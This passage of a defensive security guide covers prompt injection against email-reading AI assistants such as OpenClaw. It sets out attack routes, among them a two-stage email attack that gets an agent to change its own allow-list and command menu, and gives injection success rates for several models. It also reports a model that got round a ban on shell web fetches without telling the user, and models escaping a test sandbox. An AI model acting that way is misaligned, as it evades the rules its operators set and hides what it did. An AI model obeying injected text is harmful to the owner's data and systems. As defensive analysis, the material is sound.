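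OpenClaw also wraps outside text before a model reads it. In January 2026, when the project was called Clawdbot, its developers added markers around this text and a security notice before it. According to the change note in Clawdbot's *Gmail Pub/Sub*, the notice tells the model not to treat the text as system instructions or execute commands in it, and to ignore attempts at manipulation. The software also looks for suspicious patterns so that users can monitor them.

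The `allowUnsafeExternalContent` setting turns off the wrapping. OpenClaw's *Configuration — hooks* labels it dangerous, and it is off by default. Users can turn it on for one rule or for all Gmail messages. Someone might do so because the assistant keeps refusing to act on a colleague's instructions, but this would also remove the warning from strangers' emails covered by the same rule.

The wrapping is useful, but as with other markers, the model may follow the email's instructions anyway. Restrictions on tools apply however the model responds.

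| Agent that reads the email | Wrapping on | Wrapping off |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted reader | A successful attack can distort the summary | The same harm, but probably more often |
| Default agent with a shell | A successful attack can run commands | The same harm, but probably more often |

The firm should keep the wrapping in either case. But if it has time for only one precaution, it should set up the restricted reader, because that changes what a successful attack can do.

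### Changes to OpenClaw's mail triggers in 2026

OpenClaw's current Gmail guide recommends the best recent model available for untrusted mail, and gives GPT-5.6 Sol with a high level of reasoning as its example. An older version of the instructions, copied in OpenClaw Lab's *Gmail PubSub*, used a free version of Llama 3.3 70B with extended reasoning turned off as its example. Resistance to manipulation matters more here than for most summaries because strangers write the emails, even though a cheap model is attractive for a task that runs on every email.

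Checks on senders have also improved. OpenClaw Hub's *openclaw channel imap*, written for one email plugin, reported that OpenClaw had no built-in connection for ordinary mailboxes and that another plugin accepted every sender by default, with no SPF, DKIM or DMARC checks. The page was promoting a competing product, so its criticism needs some caution.

OpenClaw now includes its own trigger for such mailboxes, which it describes in *IMAP email trigger*. The software checks each email before any model sees it:

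1. It reads the From address and rejects the email if there is more than one.
2. It compares the address with a list of allowed senders. An empty list blocks all mail.
3. It rejects messages more than 48 hours old.
4. It performs its own DMARC check and, by default, requires a pass.

The list can contain full addresses or whole domains. For the report, the firm should list only the colleague's address, because listing the domain would admit anyone with an account there.

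Some optional settings weaken these checks. A user can tell OpenClaw to trust a DMARC result that another mail server wrote into the email. The guide warns that this can admit a message even if OpenClaw's own check fails, and that the firm's mail server must remove forged results. Another option lets a sender use a secret address, which skips both the age limit and the DMARC check. This may suit an office scanner that can't sign its mail, but anyone who learned the secret address could forge mail from the scanner.

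OpenClaw's recommended set-up sends even mail from allowed senders to the restricted reader. An email that passes the sender check is let in, but the reader gets no extra tools to handle it. This is a sensible default, because an email from a trusted person's account can contain a stranger's text. Meta's suggestion of filtering an agent's input by author would be riskier if the firm assumed that an approved author had written everything in her email.

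OpenClaw makes a similar distinction for other programs that start its agents. These programs send a shared secret called a hook token, which, according to the configuration guide, gives access but doesn't authenticate a sender. A mail service with the right token is allowed to deliver messages to OpenClaw, but those messages could come from anyone.

### Keeping the agent away from its own restrictions

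These protections depend on settings that the agent must not be able to change. OpenClaw's safeguard for such settings was flawed. Its gateway has a tool that lets an agent change the software's configuration. The developers had listed the settings that an agent must not change and allowed changes to all others, but they did not keep the list up to date as they added new settings, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026).

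An agent misled by an injected instruction could therefore have changed settings for running commands, forwarding credentials or enforcing the operator's policies, and the changes would have survived a restart. The advisory rates the flaw as high severity but doesn't report an actual attack.

Exploiting the flaw required the agent to have access to a tool reserved for the owner, but an assistant working for the owner could have that access while reading a stranger's email. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, OpenClaw's security model doesn't treat the agent as trusted.

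The danger for the firm would be a two-stage attack. A stranger's first email could get the assistant to add his address to the list of approved senders and a new command to the menu. His second email would then pass every check. A log might show an approved sender requesting an approved job, with the real attack recorded days earlier as a settings change.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.23 by listing what an agent may change instead of what it may not. The list contains a few settings for prompts, models and when the agent responds to mentions. The software blocks all other changes, so any new setting is protected until a developer adds it to the list. Changing a prompt or switching to a weaker model could still make a later injection more likely to succeed.

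The fix covers one route to the configuration. If an assistant can write files or run shell commands as the owner, it may be able to edit the configuration file directly. The firm should keep the sender list, the menu, the program that reads the menu, the report script and the sandbox settings under an account that the assistant can't use. OpenClaw lets users add small programs that process incoming messages. According to its configuration guide, these run as trusted code outside the reader's sandbox. A menu written as one of these programs could work well, but a mistake in it could expose the whole system.

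### Coding agents started from issues and chat

A menu doesn't work for every useful request. When someone reports a bug and asks a coding agent to fix it, the agent has to write and test code that nobody has approved yet. Checking the sender isn't enough either, because a trusted developer might assign the agent an issue written by a stranger, or mention the agent in a chat where a customer has posted instructions. It is safer to assume that the agent may run hostile code and to limit the damage that code can do.

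The first measure is to run each task in a new virtual machine or container (a lighter form of isolated environment) and delete it afterwards. If text in an issue leads the agent to install a malicious package, the package won't be on the machine used for the next task. However, the machine must not share writable storage with more privileged jobs. Cline's triage job shared storage with such jobs through its cache.

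The machine should also contain no lasting credentials. An agent fixing a bug may need permission to propose a change to one project, and a token that expires after the task can provide that. The agent doesn't need the password for publishing the finished software. A separate job can hold that password and run only after someone has accepted the change.

Limiting network access makes it harder for hostile code to download more software or send data out. Blocking the network completely is safest but can prevent the agent from installing packages the project needs. An alternative is to allow only a short list of sites, though stolen data can still leave through an approved site, for example if the agent can post it in a public comment.

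The last measure is to have a developer review the agent's proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the main version of the project. But projects often run automated tests before this review, and those tests execute the new code. The tests also need to run on a disposable machine without credentials, because otherwise the code could do damage before the reviewer sees it.

GitHub combined these measures when it launched its Copilot coding agent in May 2025. The agent worked in a temporary environment, could reach only a limited list of internet sites, and could change only the branches (separate lines of work within a project) it had created. The developer who requested a change couldn't approve it, and automated jobs didn't run on the agent's code until someone allowed them.

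Reviewers can still miss a well-hidden fault, especially in a large change that appears to work. Isolation protects the company's systems while the agent is working, but once someone merges malicious code, it runs wherever the project runs. A project that accepts requests from the public therefore needs careful review even with a perfect sandbox.

### Code to process a message and code the message chose

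An assistant may also need to write code to read a message properly. Suppose the colleague sends a spreadsheet of 600 expenses and asks for the total. Language models can make mistakes with long sums, so the assistant writes a short program to add the column. This differs from running a "corrected" report script that she has attached, because here she supplies only the figures and the assistant writes the program.

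The difference is clear to a person but harder for software to enforce. The assistant has to read the spreadsheet before it can write the program, and a cell could contain an injected instruction. The spreadsheet's author would then have influenced the code, so the firm can't ensure the code is safe just by checking that the assistant wrote it.

The system can instead decide what each program may reach. The program that adds the expenses needs only the spreadsheet, so it can run in a sandbox that contains a copy of that file and has no access to the network, passwords or client records. A hidden instruction that takes over the program can make it produce a wrong total or waste computing time. When the program finishes, the system deletes the sandbox. Any text the program outputs still counts as outside text, because the program could have copied an instruction from the spreadsheet into its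 answer.

The monthly report script needs the firm's private figures, so the firm has to be stricter about the code itself and should run only the version that the owner approved. If the colleague attaches a correction, the assistant can show it to the owner, who can install it after checking it.

A workable rule for the firm, then, is that any code a message may have influenced can read that message but no private data.

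The rule blocks some useful work. If the colleague asked the assistant to compare her spreadsheet with the client records, the program would need both her file and private data. If this came up often, the owner could approve a fixed comparison script. Otherwise, the owner could review the assistant's code herself.

### When the colleague's request may run

If all of these conditions hold, the firm can let the colleague's email start the monthly report without asking the owner. Otherwise, the request waits for the owner's approval.

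1. The complete From address is on a list kept by the owner, and the firm's own software has confirmed a DMARC pass with strict alignment.
2. The firm's mail system prevents employees from sending under one another's addresses, and the colleague's account requires more than a password to log in.
3. The email names one job from the menu and a month in the expected format. A fixed program reads these and ignores everything else.
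4. The owner would accept the consequences if a stranger chose when the job ran and for which month.
5. The script is the version that the owner approved. The assistant can't change the script, the menu, the sender list or the sandbox.
6. The script runs in a sandbox with a read-only copy of the figures it needs, no saved passwords and no network access.
7. The report goes to a fixed folder, whatever address or destination the email gives.
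8. The program runs the job once per message, refuses old messages and enforces a daily limit.
9. The owner gets a record of each run that names the sender, the job and the month, and she can turn the exception off.

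## Measuring the protection and the loss of usefulness

Suppose the firm adopts a rule that lets the colleague's email start the monthly report but stops every other outside message from triggering shell commands. To judge the rule, the firm has to know how often attacks still succeed and how much ordinary work the rule prevents. It can use four measures to find out.

| Measure | What it counts |
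|---|---|
| Attack success per attempt | The share of hostile messages that achieve the attacker's aim |
| Success over repeated attempts | The chance that at least one of a given number of hostile messages does so |
| Legitimate tasks completed | The share of genuine requests that the assistant finishes correctly |
| Legitimate tasks wrongly blocked | The share of genuine requests that the rule stops |

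The completion rate and the wrongly blocked rate don't add up to 100%, because assistants also fail for reasons unrelated to security. Suppose the firm tries 200 genuine requests, and the assistant completes 180 without the rule and 168 with it. The rule blocks 14 requests, two of which the assistant would have got wrong anyway. With the rule, the completion rate is 84% and the wrongly blocked rate is 7%, but the firm loses only the 12 tasks, or 6%, that the assistant would otherwise have completed.

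The firm should also measure how many tasks the assistant completes during an attack, because an attacker who can't run a command may still be able to stop the firm's work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a detection tool that discards any email or document it flags. PromptGuard blocked most attacks of one kind, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of the user's tasks because the discarded messages also contained information the agent needed.

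### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If every hostile message has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k messages succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker who sends 100 messages has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if p is 1%, and about a 10% chance if p is 0.1%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% rate as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". This seems right for an assistant with a shell, since sending 100 emails costs almost nothing.

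A firm that sees no successful attacks in 300 independent tests can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. When no attacks succeed, dividing three by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence.

To keep an attacker who sends 100 messages below a 1% chance of success, the success rate per message would have to be about 0.01%. Showing that by testing would take around 30,000 attempted attacks without a single success. A small firm can't run that many, and it would have to start again after each change of model.

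When software outside the model enforces a rule, the firm needs a different kind of test. Under a ban, no outside message should reach the shell, so a single successful attempt reveals a fault, and the firm doesn't need to estimate a success rate. It can test each of the eight paths in its inventory with a harmless instruction, such as one to create an empty file with a particular name, and then check whether the file exists. This takes an afternoon, but it can miss a path that isn't in the inventory.

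### When attempts are not independent

Repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts. The table compares the formula's predictions with measured results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls*, and the others come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
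|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, collected attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer's screen | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios |

The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the last row, the attacker made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios and succeeded about 15 times, always in the same scenario. The success rate there was about 7.5% per attempt, so an attacker who sent ten messages would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. Using the average rate of 0.54% instead would put that chance at about 5%.

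The firm has only one set-up, which might resemble the weak scenario or one of the others. It can't learn which from an average, so it has to test its own combination of tools, instructions and typical messages.

Attempts may also not be independent in a way that helps the attacker. If he can see which messages the assistant replied to, he can improve the next one, and the chance of success rises with each attempt. Sending a hundred copies of an email that has already failed helps him much less.

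The tester's sample has a similar weakness. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated tools to attack the same small model. One collected 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but retraining the model on the larger collection produced the weaker defence. At worst, new attacks hijacked that version of the model in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

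So 300 clean tests support the 1% limit only if they resemble the attacks the firm will face. If all 300 are versions of one trick, they show only how well the assistant resists that trick. The firm should ask a vendor how many distinct techniques the vendor tested, as well as how many messages.

### Injection results for current models

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives results for several kinds of work, and PromptArmor, a security vendor, has tested the same model independently. All of Anthropic's figures in the table are for the model with extended thinking, which makes it reason at length before acting.

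| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Successful attacks without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,130 attacks collected in a public contest, one attempt | 0.2% | Not reported |
| The same, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% of attempts | 0.18% |
| Operating a screen, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% of attempts | 0.25% |
| Web browsing, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% of attempts | None |
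| PromptArmor's business tasks | 10.0% | Not reported |

Published attack success rates for one model therefore range from zero to 10%. A vendor could truthfully quote any of them, so a rate means little without the test conditions. VentureBeat noted an even wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. No attack succeeded in 200 coding attempts, but when the model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

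Test conditions can make an attack easier or harder than it would be in real life. Anthropic's attackers could practise on the test scenarios and try many times, whereas a stranger usually doesn't know how the firm has configured its assistant. But the attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5, which may have made Opus 5 look stronger.

The zero for browsing is the most encouraging result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* contrasts it with OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. The zero comes from 1,290 attempts with auto mode on, so the shortcut gives an upper limit of about 0.2% on the success rate if the attempts were independent. But attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, and if we count only the 129 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable ones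 could still be as high as about 2.3%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of 12 defences that Willison described, also found that attacks adapted to a particular defence beat most published filters.

#### Comparisons between developers

In the test with contest attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded more often against the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra (30.4%) and Luna (43.9%). Anthropic published these comparisons itself, and it helped build the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers.

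PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* ranks some newer models from other companies ahead of Anthropic's. It plants attacks in long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks for outcomes including data theft and ransomware. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of tests against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against both Opus 5 and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2, and 33.3% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The margins of error for Astra and the two Claude models overlap, so their order could easily change. PromptArmor sells AI security products and designed the attacks to succeed against leading models. It labels its results "k=5", which suggests five attempts per test, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's single-attempt rates.

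OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits PromptArmor's results. Evidence on the newer GPT-6 Sol is weaker because *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes that score from another blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. The model scored 99.99% when the hostile instruction came directly from the user. If 97.13% means 2.87% of single attempts succeed, the formula gives an attacker about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 messages.

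A model's score can also depend on where the hostile text appears. Intelligibberish's *Your 'Safe' AI Model Isn't Safe When It Has Agency* (2026) summarises a study in which attacks succeeded 69.4% of the time when placed in the agent's own procedure files, 60.5% of the time in emails that seemed to come from trusted senders, and least often in web pages. This account is second-hand, but the firm can easily act on it by including test emails that appear to come from the colleague.

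### Why a low rate does not settle the question about code

A 0.2% attack success rate might be acceptable for an assistant that can only draft replies, because a successful attack produces a bad draft that the owner can delete. If the assistant has a shell, the same attack could expose every client file. The firm therefore has to consider the rate together with the number of messages an attacker can send and the worst damage one of them could do.

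The software around the model can also fail when the model doesn't. In May 2026, according to Cross, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. The flaws were in how the framework matched the model's output to tools, and they let injected text run unauthorised code. A better model score wouldn't have fixed them. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* says that some benchmarks examine individual tool calls without running the agent in a real environment. Such a test could miss a line that the assistant adds to the report script if the line only runs at the end of the month.

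Models sometimes break restrictions with no attacker involved. While monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic found a case in which the instructions forbade the model to fetch web pages with shell commands. When the web tool couldn't open a page, the model reasoned its way around the rule, used the shell and didn't tell the user. Anthropic saw attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, but this case shows why telling a model not to use a tool is a poor substitute for removing the tool.

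Newer models seem better at staying within limits, at least in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, it voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

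### Which tasks need outside text to reach powerful tools

The usefulness lost to a strict rule depends on how much of the firm's work requires text from a stranger or colleague to influence a powerful tool. Much of what people ask an assistant to do requires only the text or only the tool.

| Task | Role of the outside text | Powerful tool | Safer way to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the inbox | Supplies the content | None | Already low-risk if the reader has no other tools |
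| Suggest times for a meeting | Supplies the dates | None, if the owner sends the reply | Draft only |
| Run the monthly report for the owner | None | Shell | A session that has read no outside text |
| Rerun it for the colleague | Picks the job and the month | Shell | The fixed menu |
| Total a spreadsheet of expenses | Supplies figures and may influence the code | Code execution | A sandbox holding only that file |
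| Install software from a supplier's emailed instructions | Determines the commands | Shell | The owner checks each command |
| Fix a bug that a stranger reported | Shapes the code | Code execution | A disposable machine, then review |

Only the last two tasks need outside text to affect what runs in ways nobody can list beforehand. A ban prevents both tasks, while the alternatives in the last column allow them but take someone's time.

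Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often real office work includes such tasks. The nearest evidence comes from benchmarks, where the strictest tracking systems, such as CaMeL, failed many tasks they could otherwise complete. But researchers chose those tasks to test security, so the mix may not match real office work.

The firm can measure the loss of usefulness by recording, for a month, each request in which the assistant read outside text before calling a powerful tool. Suppose it finds 12 among 400 requests, and nine are reruns of the monthly report, which the menu handles. If the owner does the other three by hand at five minutes each, the rule adds 15 minutes to her work that month. A software company whose agent answers public bug reports might find that half its requests require a powerful tool after the agent reads outside text, and the same rule would make its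 agent nearly useless.

### Whether security and usefulness compete

LayerX claimed that Anthropic left the calendar flaw alone because its design favours autonomy and cooperation between extensions, though Anthropic itself cited users' choices and permissions. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth where security and usefulness are in direct competition* follows LayerX's account and quotes Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro, who sees a direct conflict between security and usefulness. His list of risky abilities resembles the one in Meta's Rule of Two but adds long-term storage, and each ability also makes an agent more capable. Schneider objects that hype leads people to adopt many of these abilities without thinking, but he doesn't object to risks that they take consciously and keep under control.

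The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, takes a much stricter view and advises against any agent that takes in untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, including its host machine. It doubts that limiting an agent's autonomy will fully solve a problem that comes from the model's design. On this view, the firm should remove its assistant's access to either the inbox or the shell.

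Evidence also suggests that a defence can protect an agent without making it much less useful. A training method from the team that compared the two attack tools teaches an agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, one small model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%, and standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their messages still got through in up to 10% of the hardest tasks.

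Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests are a looser parallel, since they don't deal with injection. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepted that the filters would block some harmless uses. Two months later, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, and Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. If so, many of the earlier blocks added no protection.

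Better engineering can therefore make an assistant secure with less loss of usefulness, and a crude rule can reduce usefulness without adding protection. But engineering can't remove the conflict between protection and usefulness for a task such as following a supplier's installation instructions, since the user wants the stranger to influence the commands. Schneider's test is reasonable for these tasks, though the firm can apply it only if it knows which tasks they are. For other tasks, the firm would be giving up protection to keep an ability it hardly uses.

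### What to log

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything that goes into and comes out of the model, as well as its tool and API calls (requests to other software). To check a rule about outside messages, the firm should be able to reconstruct how a command came about. For each session, the log should record:

- every outside message, file or web page the assistant read, with its source and the time
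- every tool call in full, including calls that failed
- each decision to allow or refuse a call, and the rule behind it
- each approval, with the exact prompt the owner saw and how long she took to answer
- every change to permissions, connectors, approved senders or the menu of jobs

The application should write this log, because the assistant may not report its own mistakes, as the case of the forbidden shell command shows. Its reply to the user can also look normal when an attack has succeeded. The log should be stored in an account that the assistant can't write to, or a malicious command could delete it.

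A full log contains private mail and client data, so keeping it creates another risk. The firm could keep the full text for a few weeks, then only the list of calls and decisions. It should also limit who can read the log. It shouldn't ask the same assistant to summarise the log, because the log contains the strangers' messages.

### Signs that a rule is failing

David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed calls may reveal it early. If the firm's assistant tries to use the shell several times after reading invitations from the same address, the rule has worked so far, but someone may be probing it. The owner should block the sender and check what else the assistant read.

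A command that ran is more serious if it contains a web address or file name from a recent email. A report run with no matching request is also more serious, as is a change to a startup file that nobody remembers making. In any of these cases, the firm should turn off the shell, replace any passwords the assistant could reach and trace the command back through the log.

A log with no refusals may mean that there were no attacks, or that an update switched off the check. The firm can find out by sending itself a harmless test invitation each month. If the invitation doesn't produce the expected refusal, something has changed, and the lack of refusals in the log isn't evidence that there were no attacks.

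### Signs that people are working around it

A rule can pass every technical test and still fail because it annoys people. If the assistant runs 40 commands a day and the rule wrongly blocks 2% of them, the owner loses about four in a five-day week. She may put up with that for a while, then look for a way round it. These are some of the traces she might leave:

| Sign | What may be happening |
|---|---|
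| Text the owner types matches an email in her inbox | She is pasting messages into the chat so that the assistant will act on them |
| A new "Always allow" setting appears soon after several refusals | She has given up on the prompts |
| She approves long commands within two seconds | She isn't reading them |
| The colleague's requests stop, but the reports keep appearing | Someone is running them another way |
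| The assistant's use falls sharply after the rule takes effect | People may have moved to a personal assistant that the firm doesn't control |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so the firm should ask people what they were trying to do before it tightens any restrictions. The owner may paste in an email to have it translated. If the colleague says the menu rejects "March 2026" and accepts only "2026-03", the firm can make the program accept both forms so that she no longer has that reason to avoid the menu.

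The firm should review wrongly blocked requests as regularly as suspected attacks. If the same harmless task keeps getting blocked, the firm should probably give it its own narrow tool or add it to the menu. Otherwise, someone will eventually switch off the whole rule to get that one task done, and may forget to switch it back on.
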